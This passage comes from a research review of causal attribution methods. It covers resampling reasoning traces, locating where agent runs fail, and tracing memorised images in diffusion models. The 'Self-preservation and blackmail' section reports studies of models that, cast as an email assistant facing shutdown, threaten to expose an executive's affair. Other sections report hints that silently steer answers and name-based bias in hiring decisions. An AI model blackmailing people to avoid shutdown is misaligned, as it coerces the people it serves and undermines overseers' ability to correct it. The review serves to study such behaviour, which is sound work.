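One of the problems shows why the two methods disagree. The model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first headed for 20, counting four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The success rate fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point misses the change because the model has not done the conversion yet.

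Other researchers look for the step at which the answer stops changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each answer at the end of every step. They found a sharp transition, often within a single step, after which the rest of the reasoning left the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened the traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine models often settled on an answer internally before stating it in the text. Much of the later reasoning may therefore have no effect on the answer. But as sentence 13 shows, the answer can become likely well before the model can state it, so the turning point may come earlier than the step at which the answer becomes stable.

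### Self-preservation and blackmail

If an investigator removes a sentence, the model may write the same thing again two sentences later, which makes the sentence look unimportant even if its idea matters. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how hard it is to get rid of an idea. The researchers resample from the sentence onwards and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample from there, and repeat until the idea no longer comes back. The sentence's resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives.

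They then define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only the continuations in which the idea never reappears:

$$D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Macar and colleagues used both measures on a well-known test in which a model plays Alex, a company's email assistant. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes remarks about their own survival. These remarks suggest, but do not prove, that the models blackmail Kyle in order to survive.

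The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen models, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six kinds, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, the lowest resilience of any category. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points for an outcome with even odds. Two samples of 100 from the same even distribution would differ by about 0.01 on average, so these values are best read as no detectable effect.

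Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, had higher importance. Under the simpler measure from *Thought Anchors*, the categories of sentence had appeared similarly important.

The contrast with planning is less convincing than the result for self-preservation. Counterfactual++ importance selects continuations by what happens later in them, and a continuation that never again mentions a plan to threaten Kyle is almost bound to end without a threat, so some of the importance of planning sentences comes from how the metric is defined. This selection would usually make a sentence look more important than it is, so it can't easily explain why the self-preservation statements scored so low. Inserting self-preservation statements into the reasoning also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

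Still, removing a sentence about survival leaves the threat to Alex in the emails, and the model may respond to that threat without writing about it. The experiment shows that these sentences had little effect on what followed. Macar and colleagues say that it doesn't settle whether the models have a drive for self-preservation. Testing that would require changing the prompt.

### Reasoning written under a hint

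Part of a prompt can also affect an answer without being mentioned in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues used the same small version of DeepSeek R1 as *Thought Anchors* and gave it multiple-choice questions with a wrong hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint increased how often the model chose the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

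They then cut each trace after every sentence, placed the kept part under the same question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations. This method, called transplant resampling, resembles activation patching, except that it moves text from one run to another instead of internal values. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. This increase suggests that the reasoning was not obviously flawed, since the model should otherwise have corrected it once the hint was gone.

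Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes many small choices. The rising curve alone is weak evidence for that, because they picked traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the rate would have to rise in any such trace. It would help to compare these with traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the curves looked the same, the gradual shape would reflect the questions rather than the hint. Their other finding doesn't have this weakness. Across all the traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

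They found a similar pattern of small effects when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. Here they resampled only once from each sentence, but used 500 traces for each version of a CV and averaged the results over similar sentences. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by as much as 7.5 percentage points, and a remark that one candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no in 99% of cases but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

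The CVs differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a gender and an ethnicity. A regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the resulting difference in decisions to differences in which sentences the model wrote. This figure comes from correlations, not resampling, but it also fits the idea that a detail in the prompt can influence a decision through many ordinary-looking sentences.

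### Do handwritten edits reveal causes?

The simplest way to test a step in the reasoning is to rewrite it. An investigator could replace the model's sentence with "But is this ethical?" and see whether the blackmail stops. Macar and colleagues argue that such edits can mislead because they are off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have written that sentence at that point. The model may ignore the sentence or soon return to its earlier plan, and the investigator will conclude that ethical doubts don't affect its behaviour.

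One study compared on-policy replacements with off-policy sentences, which were handwritten or taken from other models or from the same model's other traces. For the on-policy replacements, the model wrote many candidates at the chosen point, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or concern about ethics. The off-policy sentences mostly had effects close to zero on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects and in the best cases eliminated the behaviour.

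The immediate effects differed less. The table shows how often the model changed its plan just after the inserted sentence, and it includes results from mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
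| Written by the model at that point | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail test, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as on-policy ones but had far less effect on the outcome. The model seems to have often returned to its original course. Off-policy edits are not always this weak, however. In mathematics, handwritten sentences changed the plan more often than on-policy ones, perhaps because "check the last step" means much the same in any solution. In one of Anthropic's incidents, inserting a statement into the reasoning that the situation was real made every continuation stop.

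On-policy replacements can differ from one another in more than the intended meaning. One handwritten expression of doubt was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One that the model wrote, "However, that's speculative", objected specifically to the idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. Since the continuation depends only on the text so far and on new random draws, we can attribute the effect on the behaviour to that sentence. But we can't tell how much of the effect comes from doubt in general and how much from the specific objection.

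A handwritten edit tests a change that the investigator can state exactly. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) made the test more exact by deleting one sentence, keeping the rest and using no random draws. If the model then wrote a different next sentence, the deletion must have caused the change. They asked 80 people to pick which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if deleted. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

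Reading a trace is evidently a poor way to find these dependencies. But the test looks only at changes to the next sentence, which may not affect the answer. In one example, deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" led the model to start with a different part of a simple sum. Deletion also measures only a sentence's direct effect, because it leaves in place any later sentences that the deleted one may have led to. Resampling measures the total effect, including the effect through those later sentences.

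On-policy resampling better shows how the model's own choices affect the outcome. But a company that plans to insert a fixed warning into its model's reasoning should test that exact warning, because it will be off-policy in use too.

### Restarting an agent in the middle of a run

An agent's trace includes the results of its actions, so resuming it partway through also means restoring the files, databases and programs the agent was using. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how this can go wrong. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and ran a fixed script in place of a language model so that only the environment could vary.

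The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only copies would not have revealed the differences. The snapshots omitted the random number generator's position, and restoring it removed all the differences. The final result was the same in every case because the script retried failed tools. A language model might react differently to a failure, but the experiment did not test that.

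Editing the record of an agent's past actions is harder than editing its reasoning. If the agent deleted a file at step 12 and the investigator removes the deletion from the record, the file is still missing. To test the deletion's effect, the investigator has to restart the agent from a point before step 12.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured where coding agents lose their chance of success. Their main agent attempted each of 150 software repairs eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 of them and never on 28. As far as eight runs can show, the agent had little chance on those 28 from the start, so there is no later step where it lost that chance.

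The researchers concentrated on tasks that the agent solved two to six times out of eight. They rebuilt each failed run by re-executing its commands and checking that every output matched, and dropped those that did not, about a quarter. For the remaining 47 they resumed the agent from many points, about 331 times per run, and estimated

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ \text{remaining steps})$$

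where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. In 17 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss, which they call a cliff. The other 30 were gradual erosion. The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run, often while the agent was still reading files. In one run, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 after a search that led the agent to the wrong part of the program.

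Four language models also read the transcripts and marked the first mistake. Only 7 of their 162 labels fell on the step with the largest drop in measured success rate, and at 107 of the labelled steps the measured rate did not fall. Some of these 107 steps may have slightly lowered the true rate, because with the usual 16 continuations on each side, a true drop from 40% to 30% would go unnoticed about a third of the time. Two of the four models also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

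The measured curves were more useful. When the researchers restarted the agent at points where a fresh attempt looked better than continuing, it succeeded 39% of the time, against an estimated 26% if it had continued. But in simulations based on the measured curves, even this method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time.

### A correction or a lucky rerun

Many studies look for the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step where replacing the agent's action with the ideal one and regenerating everything after it turns failure into success.

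This definition works badly for an agent that sometimes succeeds. On the tasks behind Shen and colleagues' 47 failures, a fresh run succeeded about 44% of the time. If we correct a harmless first step and run the rest once, the run will succeed about 44% of the time, and whenever it does, we will wrongly name the first step as decisive. This error is most likely for the earliest steps because more of the run gets new random draws.

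Some methods never carry out the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the judge in *Who Broke the System?* reasons about the correction from the log. *DeFA* (2026) also uses a language model to assess whether a correction would have led to success. Without a rerun, a lucky result cannot distort the judgement, but the judgement also lacks the evidence that a rerun would provide.

Other methods do run the corrected version, but a useless correction can easily pass their tests by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if at least one of several proposed replacements leads to success, and it predicts the result when it can't execute the later steps. If an agent has a 20% chance of recovering without help and its later steps are random, five useless replacements will produce at least one success 67% of the time. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), the DoVer method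 accepts a correction that succeeds in two of three replays, which a useless correction would do about 10% of the time for the same agent. REFLECT runs its corrections without random draws. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it also tests placebo corrections and corrections at the wrong step, though at a slightly higher temperature.

*ReplayRCA* separates the correction from luck more directly. It restores the run to the state before step $t$, tries the replacement action $a'$ in five continuations, and subtracts the success rate of five continuations that repeat the agent's original action $a_t$:

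$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

$Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Corrections proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by an average of 51.3 percentage points over 62 failed runs, a gain too large for luck to explain. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions one other method, AED, that retries the original action for comparison where possible.

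In the 62 failed runs, the agent almost never recovered on its own, with an average success rate of 3.5%. Bad luck after the restart point therefore played little part in these failures, unlike in the runs that Shen and colleagues studied. A correction can also succeed at a later step than the earliest mistake. For example, an agent that misreads a refund policy early on may still recover if a later replacement action makes it open the policy again.

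*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws a step from the same model instead of correcting it. This requires no ideal action, but it also redraws every later step. In the turning-point trace at the start of this section, redrawing the first sentence would cut the goblin rate from 100% to 5%, even though that sentence made no difference. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically significant effect. The selected step can depend on the number of continuations, since a larger sample may make a small effect at a later step significant.

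Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose two steps each go wrong independently 30% of the time, and the run fails only if both do. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so a search for the earliest decisive step would attribute the whole failure to the first. Shah divides it between them with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be held at their actual outcomes. The failure rate is 9% when both steps are redrawn, 30% when one mistake is kept and 100% when both are. Each mistake adds 21 points if it comes first in the order and 70 if it comes second, so each gets 45.5 points. In a simulation of this case, the method estimated 44 and 45 points, but Shah has validated it only on such artificial examples.

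## Whether copied training images come from the prompt, the noise or the weights

Image models sometimes reproduce a picture from their training data instead of making a new one, which can expose private photographs or infringe copyright. Midjourney, an image-generation service, banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid pictures resembling the famous photograph of the Afghan girl. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* that banning the word does not stop the model from recreating the photograph. Other researchers have attributed such copies to the starting noise or the weights, and each explanation has led to remedies that reduce copying.

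Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger copying, 500 in all, because newer models learned from data with fewer duplicates and copy less, according to Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*. Researchers usually compare generated pictures with the training pictures using SSCD, a neural network that scores the similarity of two pictures, with 1 for identical ones. Near-exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4 average about 0.90, while pictures from ordinary training captions average 0.17. Many researchers count a score above 0.7 as a copy. "Template" copies, which repeat a composition but change details such as colours, usually score lower. When Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, tried the 500 prompts on Stable Diffusion 3, only 32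 gave scores above 0.30.

The list also affects what researchers can learn about the noise. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) found that some prompts on the list lead to copying only with particular seeds. Kim and No removed these prompts to build a stricter set of 458, most of which they had checked with ten seeds each. Removing them is sensible for studying the prompt, but an experiment on the stricter set will find little effect of the noise, because the prompts for which the noise matters most are gone. Even a prompt that passes may not lead to copying every time, because a check with ten seeds can easily miss a rare exception.

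### When the prompt overrides the noise

With an ordinary prompt, the picture depends heavily on the starting array. Wen and colleagues noticed that prompts that trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1 behave differently, because the same picture appears whatever the starting array. They suspected that the text was overriding the noise and measured its influence with

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \epsilon_w(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_w(x_t, t, \varnothing) \rVert$$

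The measure is the average size of the gap between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions, the same gap that guidance enlarges. It was larger for the 500 copying prompts than for 2,000 prompts that the researchers assumed were ordinary. From the first denoising step of a single picture, the measure detected 76% of the copying prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. From the first ten steps of 32 pictures, it detected 98.8% of the copying prompts.

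To find which words were responsible, Wen and colleagues calculated how strongly each token affects the gap. In their examples, changing the two highest-scoring tokens largely stopped the copying, while changing lower-scoring ones did not, even when that removed the artist's name. Some of these "trigger tokens" were symbols or trivial words that someone choosing words to ban would probably overlook.

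These edits are better evidence than the gap itself. A large gap shows that the prompt strongly affects the prediction, but both predictions come from the same network, so the gap could be large because the prompt is special or because training fitted the weights too closely to one picture.

### From a caption to a copy

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes mathematically, step by step, how a prompt can lead to a copy. Let $\hat{x}_t(c)$ be the network's estimate of the finished picture at step $t$ with the prompt, $\hat{x}_t(\varnothing)$ its estimate without the prompt, and $x^*$ the training picture paired with the prompt.

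If we add noise to the training picture, the error in the estimated picture is the error in the noise prediction multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. Suppose the average squared error of the noise prediction for this picture and prompt is $\varepsilon$ at the first denoising step, $T$. Then Markov's inequality gives

$$P\big(\lVert \hat{x}_T(c) - x^* \rVert \le r\big) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\bar\alpha_T}{\bar\alpha_T}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{r^2}$$

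for any distance $r$. The starting array is then almost pure noise, so the result also holds approximately when generation begins from random numbers alone. If training has made $\varepsilon$ small enough, the prompted estimate is already close to the training picture at the first step, for most starting arrays.

The unprompted estimate has nothing to identify a particular picture, so it is close to the average of all the training pictures, $\mu$. Guidance with scale $s$ combines the two estimates into approximately

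$$\mu + s\,(x^* - \mu)$$

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 on average and 0.6 in the training picture, a guidance scale of 7.5 raises the estimate to 1.25. The sampler therefore moves strongly towards the features that distinguish the training picture from the average.

This also affects the unprompted prediction at the next step. Let $x_{t-1}$ be the next array with guidance and $x_{t-1}^{\varnothing}$ the array that the unprompted prediction alone would have given. Then

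$$x_{t-1} - x_{t-1}^{\varnothing} = s\,\eta_t\,\big[\hat{x}_t(c) - \hat{x}_t(\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\eta_t$ is a positive number set by the noise schedule. The network makes both of its next predictions from $x_{t-1}$. The unprompted prediction never receives the prompt, but the array it starts from already contains the prompt's influence.

For the finished picture, the account gives

$$x_0 - x^* = \big[\hat{x}_1(c) - x^*\big] + (s-1)\big[\hat{x}_1(c) - \hat{x}_1(\varnothing)\big]$$

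At a guidance scale of 7.5, a difference of 0.02 between the final prompted and unprompted estimates adds 0.13 to the error. A copy is therefore normally accurate only if the unprompted estimate also shows the training picture. If this account is right, removing the prompt for the last few steps would probably be too late to prevent the copy.

The derivation assumes that the network makes the best possible predictions, and the guarantee for the first step may be weak in practice. If $\bar\alpha_T$ is 0.005, the fraction in front of $\varepsilon$ is 199, so the guarantee is useful only if the training error is tiny. A smaller $\bar\alpha_T$ improves the approximation for pure noise but increases this fraction. The derivation also starts from a low training error for one picture and its caption, which is a property of the weights, so it explains how a prompt brings out a copy that the network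 has already learned.

Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) provide theoretical evidence that diffusion models only need to memorise at low noise levels, where the sampler usually fills in fine detail. If they are right, copying that begins at the first step, when the noise is greatest, results from training and can be avoided without giving up good pictures.

### Padding after the prompt

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a text encoder called CLIP to turn a prompt into 77 embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The first is for a start token, followed by one for each token of the prompt and one for an end token. If the prompt is short, copies of the end token fill the remaining places. CLIP's training optimised only the embedding of the first end token to summarise the whole text, but the image model uses all 77.

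Kim and No tested which embeddings matter by setting some to zero and comparing the new picture with the original output. When they kept the embeddings of the prompt's words and zeroed those of the end token and the padding, the picture became incoherent and its similarity to the original was only 0.04. When they zeroed the word embeddings and kept the rest, the similarity was 0.42. They conclude that the word embeddings have little influence on copying and that the padding has a lot.

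The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. Kim and No use 0.5 as the cut-off for a copy, so a drop to 0.42 is not negligible. But the difference between 0.42 and 0.04 is large enough to show that most of the influence comes from the end token and the padding.

This is compatible with trigger tokens because the two experiments intervene at different points. CLIP passes information forward through the text, so the end token and the padding contain information from every word. Changing a trigger word before CLIP reads the prompt therefore changes these later embeddings too, whereas deleting only that word's own embedding afterwards leaves its information in the padding.

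Kim and No also report that near-exact copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text encoder and no longer pads prompts with end tokens. This fits their explanation, but newer models also tend to have fewer duplicates in their training data, which reduces copying by itself. Changing only the padding in version 1.4 is a better test, and they found that replacing the padding with exclamation marks and removing the end token's embedding suppressed copying.

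### Starting noise and the attraction basin

Two groups have shown that the starting noise affects copying, because changing it can prevent a copy even when the prompt stays the same. Jeon, Kim and No (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, describe a memorised picture as a sharp peak in the model's learned probabilities, where any small change to the picture makes it much less likely. They can detect this sharpness at the first denoising step, and they adjust the starting noise to reduce it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting Initial Noise to Mitigate Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adjust the noise to reduce the initial gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt.

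Han and colleagues build on the idea of an attraction basin from Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues' *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024). The basin is a region of partly denoised pictures where guidance pulls the result towards the training picture. If guidance is on from the first step, the picture stays in the basin. Without guidance, it often leaves after some steps, and the gap between the predictions with and without the prompt then drops sharply. Jain and colleagues therefore leave guidance off until the gap has dropped. They can also reverse the guidance at first to push the picture out of the basin sooner.

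Suppose the caption "a programmer at her desk" has such a basin. Without guidance, the picture leaves the basin after 5 steps with one starting array and after 20 steps with another. The table shows what this hypothetical model would produce.

| Guidance begins at | Array that leaves after 5 steps | Array that leaves after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | copy | copy |
| Step 10 | new picture | copy |
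| Step 25 | new picture | new picture |

The noise will appear to make no difference if guidance begins at step 1, but it determines the outcome if guidance begins at step 10. The prompt matters in either case, because another caption would have a different basin or none. On this account, copying results from an interaction between the prompt, the noise and the timing of the guidance, in a network whose weights created the basin. The account also explains how Wen and colleagues could find the noise irrelevant while Han and colleagues found that different noise arrays leave the basin at different times.

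A long delay before switching on guidance often gives pictures that match the prompt poorly, so it helps to leave the basin early. Han and colleagues do this by changing the starting noise, which lets them switch guidance on sooner.

However, neither noise method shows that some arrays are generally prone to copying. Both use the prompt to calculate how to change the array, so the new array may suit only that prompt. Reusing it with other prompts that trigger copying would be a simple test. The original array may also have been ordinary. If nearly every random array leads to the copy, the method has prevented it by finding one of the few that avoid it.

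*You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) changes the guidance differently, steering the picture away from the training picture and towards another that still matches the prompt. It reports good results with two model architectures.

### Neurons and attention heads

A network can only copy a picture it has learned, so the weights are always part of the cause. Researchers dispute whether a small, identifiable part of the network is responsible. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to trace memorised pictures to individual neurons. Its method, NeMo, identifies neurons in the cross-attention layers that are unusually active when the model receives a prompt that produces a copy, then tests how each affects the copy. Pruning these neurons (setting their weights to zero) reduced copying with little effect on other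 pictures.

In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) used a pruning method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and the activity that passes through it. They found much the same neurons for different groups of prompts that made Stable Diffusion 1.5 copy training images. Pruning also reduced copying in Stable Diffusion 2.0.

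Lian and colleagues looked at attention heads instead. For each cross-attention head, they compared the attention map $A^c$ with the prompt to the map $A^{\varnothing}$ without it, using

$$S = 1 - \frac{\langle A^c, A^{\varnothing} \rangle}{\lVert A^c \rVert\,\lVert A^{\varnothing} \rVert}$$

A score of 0 means the prompt does not change the attention pattern. For copied pictures, a few heads in the first four of the 16 cross-attention layers had much higher scores than the rest, while the scores for other pictures were more even.

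They then weakened three heads in each of these four layers. Copying fell substantially when they weakened the highest-scoring heads, moderately when they chose heads at random, and hardly at all when they weakened the lowest-scoring heads. This comparison matters because damaging any part of a network might disrupt a precise copy.

Their final method removes only the part of a head's output that lies along the difference between the prompted and unprompted outputs. The table shows the results of applying it to different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A separate version of CLIP scored how well the pictures matched their prompts.

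| Layers changed | Similarity to the training picture | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.301 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.269 |
| 8 to 11 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| 12 to 15 | 0.396 | 0.297 |
| 4 to 15 | 0.218 | 0.193 |
| All | 0.069 | 0.174 |

The first four layers clearly have the largest effect, but the title's claim that memorisation "lives" in a few heads goes further than these results support. Changing all the later layers also removed most of the similarity, though the pictures then matched their prompts much less well. The method also chooses the heads separately for each picture, using the attention maps from the first step. It therefore shows that the prompt's influence passes through these heads, but doesn't show that the network stores the training picture there.

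NeMo gives some independent support for Lian and colleagues' choice of heads. In the first four layers, those heads contained 77% of the neurons that NeMo identified. Three heads chosen at random from the eight in each layer would contain about 37.5%.

The gap between prompted and unprompted predictions, which Wen and colleagues used as a sign of the prompt's influence, can also be evidence about the weights. In *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, Kim and Lee (2026) note that a copied region varies very little between outputs. Low variation alone doesn't prove copying, since a prompt that asks for a black background will always give black pixels. They therefore subtract a baseline that fits the data less closely, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier, less trained version. What remains should come from overfitting,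 where the network has fitted particular examples too closely. They show that the gap Wen and colleagues used approximates this difference.

Kim and Lee's method also shows where in the picture the copying occurs. Suppose two pictures of 64 by 64 pixels can each vary in 64 independent ways. In one, the variation affects the shape and lighting of the whole picture, while in the other it is confined to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels and the remaining 4,032 pixels always match a training picture. A single number for the whole picture would not distinguish them. On Stable Diffusion, the method's maps matched the known copied regions better than those from an earlier method that used attention.

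### Copies that return after pruning

*Finding Dori*, a later paper by Kowalczuk and all five researchers behind *Finding NeMo*, argues against the idea that a few weights are responsible for copied images. The researchers pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 using NeMo and Wanda, after which the original captions seldom or never produced copies. They then looked for other text embeddings that could still reproduce the images. This search recovered most of the images. It almost never reproduced images that the model had not memorised, so the copies must have come from information still in the network.

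The inputs that reproduced a single memorised picture were scattered widely. They also produced very different activations in the network, about as different as those for separate memorised pictures. As a result, both pruning methods selected different weights depending on which input they analysed. Removing many more weights with Wanda stopped the copies but also damaged the model's ability to make other pictures.

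Some of the earlier studies' findings still stand. Pruning usually stopped the original caption from producing its copy, so the pruned weights were necessary for that caption. But other inputs could produce the same picture without those weights. The neurons that Chavhan and colleagues found for many different prompts may be a route that ordinary captions share, rather than where the network stores the pictures.

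Kowalczuk and colleagues had more success when they retrained all the weights to produce new pictures from many of the inputs that had triggered copies. The search then failed for nearly all the memorised pictures, and overall image quality did not suffer. Training a small set of added weights did not work. These results support their view that the memorised information is spread through the network, although changing every weight cannot show which ones mattered.

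The head-suppression method has not been tested in the same way. Lian and colleagues tested it with the captions known to trigger copies. It might work better on unusual inputs because it selects the heads again each time, but it might also fail if those inputs bypass the strongest heads in the first four layers.

### Leaving the prompt and the noise unchanged

Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, keep the prompt, the starting noise and the weights, and change only how the network distributes its attention over the text. During the first few denoising steps, they spread the attention on each token over neighbouring tokens. Throughout generation, they also double the contribution of the prompt's words and cut that of the padding to a tenth. For a whole row of attention $A$, the changed row is

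$$\hat{A} = (1-\alpha)\,A + \alpha\,B(A)\,\Lambda$$

where $B$ spreads the attention, $\Lambda$ contains the multipliers for the words and the padding, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With narrow spreading, a token surrounded by other words keeps about 40% of its attention. Doubling this gives 80%, so the token has less influence than before even though the words together have twice as much.

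The researchers tested the parts of the method with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 340 of the 500 prompts, using the same starting noise for every version of the method. "Rescaled" means they adjusted each row so its total attention was 1.

| Version | Similarity to the training picture | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.547 | 0.303 |
| New multipliers only | 0.205 | 0.260 |
| New multipliers and spreading | 0.209 | 0.269 |
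| New multipliers only, rescaled | 0.383 | 0.291 |
| New multipliers and spreading, rescaled | 0.331 | 0.279 |

In the version that Joo and colleagues recommend, the multipliers account for nearly all of the reduction in copying, while the spreading improves the match to the prompt. Rescaling undoes about half of the multipliers' effect, so a large part of the reduction comes from lower total attention to the text. Since the multipliers reduce the padding, this agrees with Kim and No's finding about the padding's role.

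Another experiment tested whether copying depends on the size or the direction of the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions. At each step, the researchers calculated the gap with and without a rescaled version of their method, then combined the size of one with the direction of the other. Changing only the direction reduced the similarity by 0.203, about as much as changing both, while changing only the size reduced it by 0.048.

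A prompt therefore produces a copy partly because of the direction in which it pushes the picture, not only because it pushes too strongly. Weakening the push by the amount in this experiment leaves most of the copying in place, though weakening it much more might stop the copying, as Wen and colleagues' remedy assumes. In another test, doubling the contribution of the prompt's words made pictures match the prompt better without increasing copying.

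The method also partly worked on DeepFloyd IF, which has a different text encoder, reducing template copies from 56 to 29 over 144 pictures. But the pictures matched their prompts less well and scored lower on a model of human preferences.

### How the remedies compare

The table compares remedies for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first seven rows come from Lian and colleagues' tests on all 500 prompts and show, for each method, a setting that brings the similarity to between 0.16 and 0.19. Without a remedy, the match to the prompt was 0.301 both in those tests and in Joo and colleagues' own. The pruning figures cover only near-exact copies, which have a higher similarity before pruning.

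| Remedy | What it changes | Similarity to the training picture | Match to the prompt and image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random extra words | prompt | 0.51 to 0.19 | match 0.239; often adds unrelated objects |
| Wen and colleagues | prompt embedding | 0.51 to 0.19 | match 0.253; often adds unrelated objects |
| Han and colleagues | starting noise | 0.51 to 0.17 | match 0.246; some blur and lost detail |
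| Jeon and colleagues | starting noise | 0.51 to 0.17 | match 0.245; some blur and lost detail |
| Jain and colleagues | guidance | 0.51 to 0.19 | match 0.232; often adds unrelated objects |
| Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) | attention to the start token | 0.51 to 0.18 | match 0.247; better overall quality in their own test |
| Lian and colleagues | attention heads | 0.51 to 0.16 | match 0.259; quality third best of the seven |
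| Joo and colleagues | attention to words and padding | 0.54 to 0.23 | match 0.273; lower preference score |
| NeMo pruning | selected neurons | 0.90 to 0.33 | overall quality largely kept |
| Wanda pruning | selected weights | 0.90 to 0.20 | overall quality largely kept |
| Kowalczuk and colleagues | all the weights | nearly all copies gone, even after a search for other inputs | overall quality slightly better |

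Changing the prompt, the noise, the guidance or the attention can each remove most of the similarity between an output and a training image. If a copy depends on several of these at once, changing any one of them will prevent it, so the success of one remedy is weak evidence that the others target the wrong cause.

The differences in the match to the prompt are more informative about the remedies than about the causes. Lian and colleagues' method does best among the first seven, but they were comparing their own method with other people's, and they did not test Joo and colleagues' method. Interpolating between two settings of the head-suppression method gives a match of about 0.272 at a similarity of 0.23, almost the same as Joo and colleagues' 0.273. This comparison is rough because the two groups used slightly different settings and versions of the copy detector.

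Results on newer models may also differ. Lian and colleagues tested five remedies on the 32 prompts that still gave some similarity in Stable Diffusion 3, and all five reduced the average similarity from 0.337 to between 0.222 and 0.244. Adding random words worked almost as well as suppressing selected heads, but the images matched the prompt less closely.

A company also has to decide when to apply a remedy. Joo and colleagues tried theirs only on prompts that Wen and colleagues' first-step test had flagged. This left most ordinary pictures unchanged, but the test missed some of the copying prompts, so similarity on the copying prompts fell only from 0.549 to 0.348, compared with 0.208 when they treated every prompt.

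### A crossed experiment for copying

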